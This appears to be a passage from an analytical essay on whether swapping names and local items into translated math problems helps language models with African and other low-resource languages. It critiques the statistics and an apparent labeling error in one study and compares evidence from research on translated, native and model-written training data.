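A rough calculation shows how large a gap must be to be unlikely by chance. Suppose that under one prompt, 20 of the 250 problems are right in one version and wrong in the other. If each of the 20 is equally likely to favor either version, independently of the others, the net difference has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 answers, which is 1.8 points. Averaging three prompts reduces this to 1 point at best, so the 95% margin is at least 2 points either way. Of the 34 gaps for models trained on 1,000 localized problems, only Gemma's 2.93 points in Sotho is larger than that, and the same gap is zero with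 5,000 examples.

The average gap is more informative than the number of positive gaps. In the runs with 1,000 examples, Gemma's average gap across the 17 languages was 0.46 points after training on localized problems and 0.06 after training on translated ones. For Llama, the averages were −0.05 and −0.29. Both differences are in the hoped-for direction and amount to about three answers in 750 for Gemma and two for Llama. Given how much the gaps vary between languages, either difference could easily be due to chance.

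### What a positive gap can hide

Even a large positive gap wouldn't show that training had helped. Suppose a model scores 20% on the translated test and 19% on the localized one before training, then 15% and 16% afterwards. Its gap has risen from −1 to +1, so it now counts as robust, even though it scores lower on both tests.

The published version could have settled this, but its tables give only the gaps after training. They omit the trained models' accuracy, their gaps before training and any measure of uncertainty.

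The higher counts in the published version partly reflect the choice of training size. Azime and colleagues say that languages need different amounts of data, but they don't explain how they chose the amount for each. Picking a size after seeing the results would raise the counts even if training had no effect. With three sizes and an even chance of a positive gap at each, about 15 of the 17 languages would have at least one positive gap. Each choice of size applies to all four mixes, which limits how much it could raise all the counts together.

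The full results also seem to contain a mistake. For Llama, the gaps with 10,000 and 25,100 training examples are identical in all 17 languages and all four mixes. For Gemma, the two sizes also have the same 17 sets of numbers, but ten sets appear under different languages. For instance, Hausa's results with 10,000 examples match Amharic's with 25,100. The results for both sizes probably come from the same runs, with some labels mixed up. The main table includes the Hausa and Amharic results as if they were separate.

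Shared wording could also produce a positive gap. A Gemini model edited both the localized training problems and the localized test, while people had translated the original test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It trained models in Greek on text from one commercial model family and tested them on GSM8K problems translated by the same family. Before training, one model scored 95.6% on 250 problems translated by people and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. After training on reasoning examples, its score fell to 93.6% on the human-translated problems and rose to 95.3% on the machine-translated ones.

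The effect is probably smaller in the African data, where Gemini changed only a few words per problem. A team could check for it by having people make the same swaps in a sample of test problems. Reporting both scores before and after several training runs would answer most of the other questions.

### Translated text against native text

No published study seems to directly compare swapped and native training data for cultural knowledge. The closest evidence comes from studies of translated and model-written text.

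In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They then trained small models, with about 2 billion parameters, from scratch on either this text or native web text. On standard benchmarks in five European languages, the models trained on translated text needed 72% less training to match the scores of those trained on native text. With equal training, they scored about 15% higher.

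The English source had passed a strict quality filter, and its higher quality could explain the whole advantage. Many of the benchmarks were also translated from English. Each model was trained only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The results were different for Norwegian, where models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. But on Norwegian versions of two American tests, which people had localized by hand, models trained on translated text did better in the later stages of training. A localized benchmark can therefore fail to test knowledge that translated training data lacks. Swapping entities in the training text wouldn't have supplied the idioms, because it only replaces items such as names and foods.

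*DaKultur* (2025) found a similar gap in Danish when native speakers judged models' answers to questions about Danish culture. Training on translated instructions was enough to make models answer in Danish, but it added little cultural knowledge. The judges accepted answers from SnakModel, which was also trained on native Danish text, more than twice as often as answers from the other models, but they still accepted at most 42% of SnakModel's answers. SnakModel was probably trained on more Danish text than the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of native writing.

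### Model-written training data

A language model can also write new training examples from local sources. For *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) made 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages. About 7.3 million were reasoning problems, with the Indian-language versions translated from English. The other 2.2 million were new examples, most based on Wikipedia pages in the same language. The researchers trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on each part separately. They then used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers to everyday questions from India with those of five other models.

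The model trained on the new examples won 52.1% of its comparisons, and the one trained on translated problems won 46.4%. The published ranking nevertheless places the model trained on translated problems higher, with 1,537 Elo points against 1,483. Elo ratings change after every comparison and can depend on the order of the comparisons. Each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons against the same opponents, so the win rate is probably the better measure.

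The difference is small. Shortening the maximum length of the training examples had a larger effect, raising the win rate of the model trained on both parts from 61.8% to 71.1%. The two parts also differ in size and in their tasks. GPT-4o, which judged the outputs, agreed with people only 45% to 60% of the time on qualities such as fluency.

The best result for cheap synthetic data comes from *MIDB* (2025), which used an automatic system to revise translated training examples. Models trained on the revised examples did 12.1% to 30.8% better on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different cultures, than models trained on the originals. This result supports automatic rewriting but not swapping names alone, because the revisions added local knowledge, whereas a swap has to keep the old answer.

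Adding cultural material to training data doesn't always help. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) trained an existing model further on examples rich in cultural content. Across several benchmarks, some of them about culture, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.0. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that training on Indian-language data usually failed to improve models' knowledge of Indian culture. If training on text in a culture's language, or about that culture, can fail to add knowledge, changing names and currencies is unlikely to add much.

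### What repeated substitutes might teach

Swapped training data could also give a model a narrower picture of a culture. This is an inference from how language models learn, as none of these studies measured it.

A language model learns to predict words about as often as they occur in similar contexts. For a single blank, its average training loss is

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is how often word i fills the blank in the training data and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. If half the boys in a Hindi training set have the name Aarav, the model does best by giving Aarav a probability of one half. The same holds for combinations of words. A model trained on many Somali problems set in villages, or Pakistani problems about boxed curry, could learn to produce more of them.

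How strongly swapped data affects what a model writes depends on the training method. Teams often train a model only on the answers, so names that appear only in the questions have less effect. But GSM8K's worked solutions repeat many of the characters' names and the things they buy or sell. Training on a few thousand math problems may also change only how a model writes math problems, not how it writes stories or advice.

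The risk would be greater in a language with little native text. Idahl and colleagues' translated Maltese data has about 180 times as many tokens as a large collection of native Maltese web text. They kept the original entities, but if a team replaced those from a short list, most of the people, towns and foods in a model's Maltese training data would come from that list.

A team could measure the effect fairly easily by asking the model for several hundred stories before and after training and comparing the variety of names, foods and settings. Training a second copy on the same problems, with names drawn from a civil register, would show how much of any loss of variety came from the repeated substitutes.
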